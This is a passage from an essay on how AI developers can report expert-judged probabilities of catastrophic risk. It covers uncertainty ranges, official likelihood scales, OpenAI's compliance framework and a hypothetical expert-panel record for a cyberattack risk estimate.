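It is reasonable for readers to trust a number somewhat less when they learn that it is uncertain. More worryingly, when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range in their second experiment, participants' sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. The participants had nothing to compare the width with. A reader of a risk report might also react to "0.5% to 2%" and "0.01% to 10%" in much the same way unless the developer adds that the second means the experts disagree by a factor of 1,000.

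The third experiment suggests giving a best estimate as well as a range. Participants read about a fall in unemployment, estimated at 116,000 with a very wide range of 17,000 to 215,000. Their trust in the figure held up when they saw both the estimate and the range, but dropped when they saw only the range.

These experiments all used statistics from official or neutral sources. A company that reports on the dangers of its own product starts with less trust, and its ranges may span several powers of ten. Kerr and colleagues also mention a contrary study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less. Stating uncertainty did not raise trust in any of their own comparisons. A developer should therefore publish ranges because they are informative, without expecting them to make the company look more honest.

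### Official scales

An author who uses words as well as numbers can define the words with an official scale, but the scales differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% to the IPCC, 66% to 90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and 60% to 90% to NATO. "Very unlikely" means less than 10% to the IPCC and 5% to 20% in the standard for US intelligence analysts. British defence intelligence has its own list of terms. A developer that borrows a scale should therefore name it or, better, print the range each time it uses a term.

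The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". This is logical but confuses readers, who may think that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. EFSA adapted the IPCC's scale so that the ranges do not overlap. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also notes that the research unanimously criticises using the words without numbers. Budescu and colleagues recommend also adjusting the range to each statement, such as "likely (80%–90%)" for one event and "likely (66%–85%)" for another that scientists know less about.

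IPCC authors use the likelihood scale to rate how probable an event is, and a second scale, for confidence, to rate how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* explains that authors generally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high. EFSA instead treats the figures on its scale as subjective probabilities, which an expert can give even when the evidence is thin.

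These approaches would produce very different reports if applied to AI. A developer who followed the IPCC's approach would often have to write "low confidence" and give no probability, because nobody has good evidence about the rarest catastrophes. A developer who followed EFSA's would give a probability range and call it a judgement. EFSA's approach is more useful to someone who has to decide about a release next week, provided the developer also states how weak the evidence is, so that the reader can distinguish a well-supported 1% from a guess.

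Neither scale was designed for very small probabilities. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. One of Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objectives sets a limit of one in ten million. The IPCC term would apply to that probability and also to a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe, which is 90,000 times as large. For such risks, a developer needs numbers, or at least a scale in powers of ten.

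### What current AI rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet the minimum requirements of both.

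OpenAI counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion of damage in a single incident. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It is still developing an approach to harmful manipulation.

OpenAI expresses these estimates as risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The tiers describe what a model can do. In the second of three cyber tiers, for example, a model removes the obstacles that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. Someone still has to judge how likely criminals are to use that ability and how much damage they would do. OpenAI does not commit to publishing that judgement as a number or to stating a range for it. If OpenAI's reading of the rules is correct, a developer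 can comply with both without publishing any judged probability.

OpenAI's commitments on uncertainty are more definite. It treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may get out of the model, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Few of the risk estimates discussed so far come with such conditions, and readers would benefit if OpenAI published its own.

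Outside review is optional in the framework. OpenAI "may" ask independent experts to help assess a risk or judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and takes their recommendations into account "as available and appropriate". For each model, a reader therefore needs to know whether OpenAI asked any experts, what they said, and whether OpenAI followed their advice.

For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for instance by a serious incident. It will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The first exception is too broad for a probability based on expert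 judgement, because criminals can learn to use an unchanged model better and experts can change their minds about the risk.

### A record for a judged number

The rules allow a developer to disclose more than they require. Earlier sections cover most of what a reader needs to check a number based on expert judgement, and it fits on a page. In the invented example below, a developer has decided to release a model only if the chance of a very costly cyberattack is below 1%.

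| Entry | Hypothetical content |
|---|---|
| Exact question | What is the probability that, within 12 months of the release of Model M, someone uses it in a cyberattack that causes more than \$1 billion of losses and would have failed without it? |
| Experts and their interests | The developer invited 19 people and 7 took part. A and B are employees, C is a paid consultant, and D to G have no financial tie to the company. |
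| Evidence shown to them | Test results for the model and its safeguards, and insurers' data on past losses. They did not see how two test attacks got past the safeguards. |
| Individual answers | A 0.05%, B 0.1%, C 0.2%, D 0.3%, E 0.5%, F 1%, G 4% |
| Reasons | A to F: losses this large are very rare, and the safeguards stopped nearly all test attacks. |
| Dissent | G: the tests covered only known methods, and real attackers would have months to find new ones. |
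| Aggregation rule | Mean with equal weights, chosen before the experts answered. Result: 0.9%. |
| Later revisions | G said 6% before the discussion and 4% after it. Nobody else changed. The mean before the discussion was 1.2%. |
| Sensitivity | The median is 0.3%. The mean is 0.4% without G, and 1.2% without A and B. |
| What would change the estimate | G would go below 1% if an outside team spent three months on the safeguards and failed. A to E would go above 1% after any attack with the model that caused \$100 million of losses. |

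The developer could summarise all this as "our experts judge the risk to be very low" without saying anything false. But the full record shows that the panel's mean is under the limit only because one expert changed her answer during a discussion, that the two lowest answers came from employees, and that the outside experts and the consultant, taken together, were over the limit. A reader who saw the record might still support the release, since A and B may know the safeguards best, but she would know to ask G what persuaded her and to request the three-month test.

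The wording of the question needs the most care. Budescu and colleagues point out that when the IPCC calls a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents very unlikely, readers may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt, as well as about the probability. The seven experts would have the same problem with "a serious cyberattack". The phrase "would have failed without it" is still difficult because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so the developer should say how it would settle a disputed case.

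Most readers will see only a summary, so the developer should write it with equal care. For this panel it might read: "Seven experts put the chance of such an attack within a year at 0.9% on average, or about 9 in 1,000. Their answers ranged from 0.05% to 4%. This is a judgement, not a measured frequency. The average is just below our limit of 1%, but was above it before the experts discussed the risk." This is three sentences longer than "our experts judge the risk to be very low", but a journalist could quote it without misleading anyone.

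### Showing confidence to the person who decides

For executives or regulators with little time and no technical training, Barrett and colleagues recommend a picture with at least four separate ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the calculated confidence in the claim. Agreement counts only if it includes reviewers with different incentives, such as a regulator. Like the IPCC's two scales, separate ratings stop a good score on one point from hiding a bad score on another. The invented panel would rate poorly on agreement because its members' estimates differ by a factor of 80, even though their average is below the limit.

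Barrett and colleagues show a low calculated confidence in their example figure because they expect that result for a realistic cyber case, and they think it would justifiably prompt questions from the decision-maker. They also want the developer to define "unacceptable risk" numerically, for instance as more than an X% chance of losses above \$Y billion. Where possible, they would plot the whole distribution of losses, though their own method could not produce one.

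A written judgement from the reviewer, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, can accompany the picture. In it, the reviewer says whether the system satisfies the claim and why, which doubts she explored, how she dealt with bias, and what evidence could prove her wrong. The executive can then question her about the judgement.

Their advice to state risks negatively, as a 10% chance of harm instead of a 90% chance of no harm, is more debatable. They cite medical research in which patients accepted a treatment more readily when told the chance of no harm. But choosing the wording that makes people more cautious also steers them. A developer can avoid this by giving both figures: "in 10 cases out of 100 we would expect harm, and in 90 we would not."

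Nobody has yet shown that the four-part picture helps executives decide. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such pictures in randomised trials run independently of the designers. A trial could give half the managers in a group the picture and the other half a page of text, then ask all of them what the main doubt is and what they would do. The designers would learn more from wrong answers than from asking the managers which version they preferred.

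Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the decision-maker write a short statement claiming that she understands the safety case well enough to decide. She would support this claim by explaining the argument, predicting what would follow if parts of it changed, and challenging it. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. They worry that a company under time pressure could use AI to write a convincing safety case that nobody there really understands. They devised tests for such a statement but have not tried them on anyone.

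### Objections to disclosing judged numbers

Many organisations avoid numbers because a number can look more rigorous than it is. Reporting a panel mean of 0.9% implies that someone can tell 0.9% from 1.1%, and no expert on AI misuse can. The invented case depends on this difference, so the decision-maker should treat it as undecided and ask for more evidence. Using a phrase instead would have left the experts' knowledge just as vague and made each reader choose a number. In the climate experiments, readers' choices probably varied more than the authors' own opinions did. It is better to round the number, give the range, and say that the number is a judgement. If the experts have no basis for a number, the developer can leave that entry blank and explain why. This only partly solves the problem, because people who repeat the number may drop the range, and readers pay little attention to how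 wide the range is.

Named experts may come under pressure. An employee who answers 4% could hold up a release that her colleagues have worked on for a year, and an outside expert who answers 0.05% could face public anger after an attack. The developer can publish the list of names and the list of answers separately, with letters in place of names, and let only an outside reviewer see which answer belongs to whom. This protects people poorly on a small panel, since in the example anyone who knows that C is the only consultant can look up C's answer. The developer could instead report interests by group, giving for example an average of 0.075% for the two employees and 1.2% for the other five. Readers would still learn whether financial ties are associated with lower answers.

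Some evidence is dangerous to publish. Details of the two test attacks that got past the safeguards could help criminals, and OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. But most of the record, including the answers, the aggregation rule and the sensitivity results, would not help an attacker, and the developer can state the question and the dissent in general terms. It can mark each omission and show the full record to a reviewer, who says publicly whether anything left out would change the conclusion. If only some experts saw secret evidence, the developer should report the two groups' answers separately, unless the difference would reveal too much.

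A developer could also fill in every entry honestly but choose the question, panel or rule that gives the answer it wants. With the same seven answers and a limit of 0.5%, the developer could not go ahead with the release if the rule were to use the mean, but could if it were to use the median. The developer can prevent this by giving the question, the list of invited experts, the rule and the limit to an outsider before anyone answers. It would then have to explain any later change publicly.

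The experts can also answer strategically. With seven experts, equal weights and a limit of 1%, any one of them can block the release by answering 7%, whatever the others say, but none can force an approval in the same way. Withholding the limit and the rule for combining answers until the panel has finished makes it harder for an expert to choose an answer that produces the outcome they want, and requiring a written reason also helps.

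People may start filling in the ten entries without thinking, especially if a developer has to produce hundreds of records. The result would be the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn of. The developer can avoid this by keeping full records only for the few judgements that could reverse the decision, and writing a line or two for the rest.
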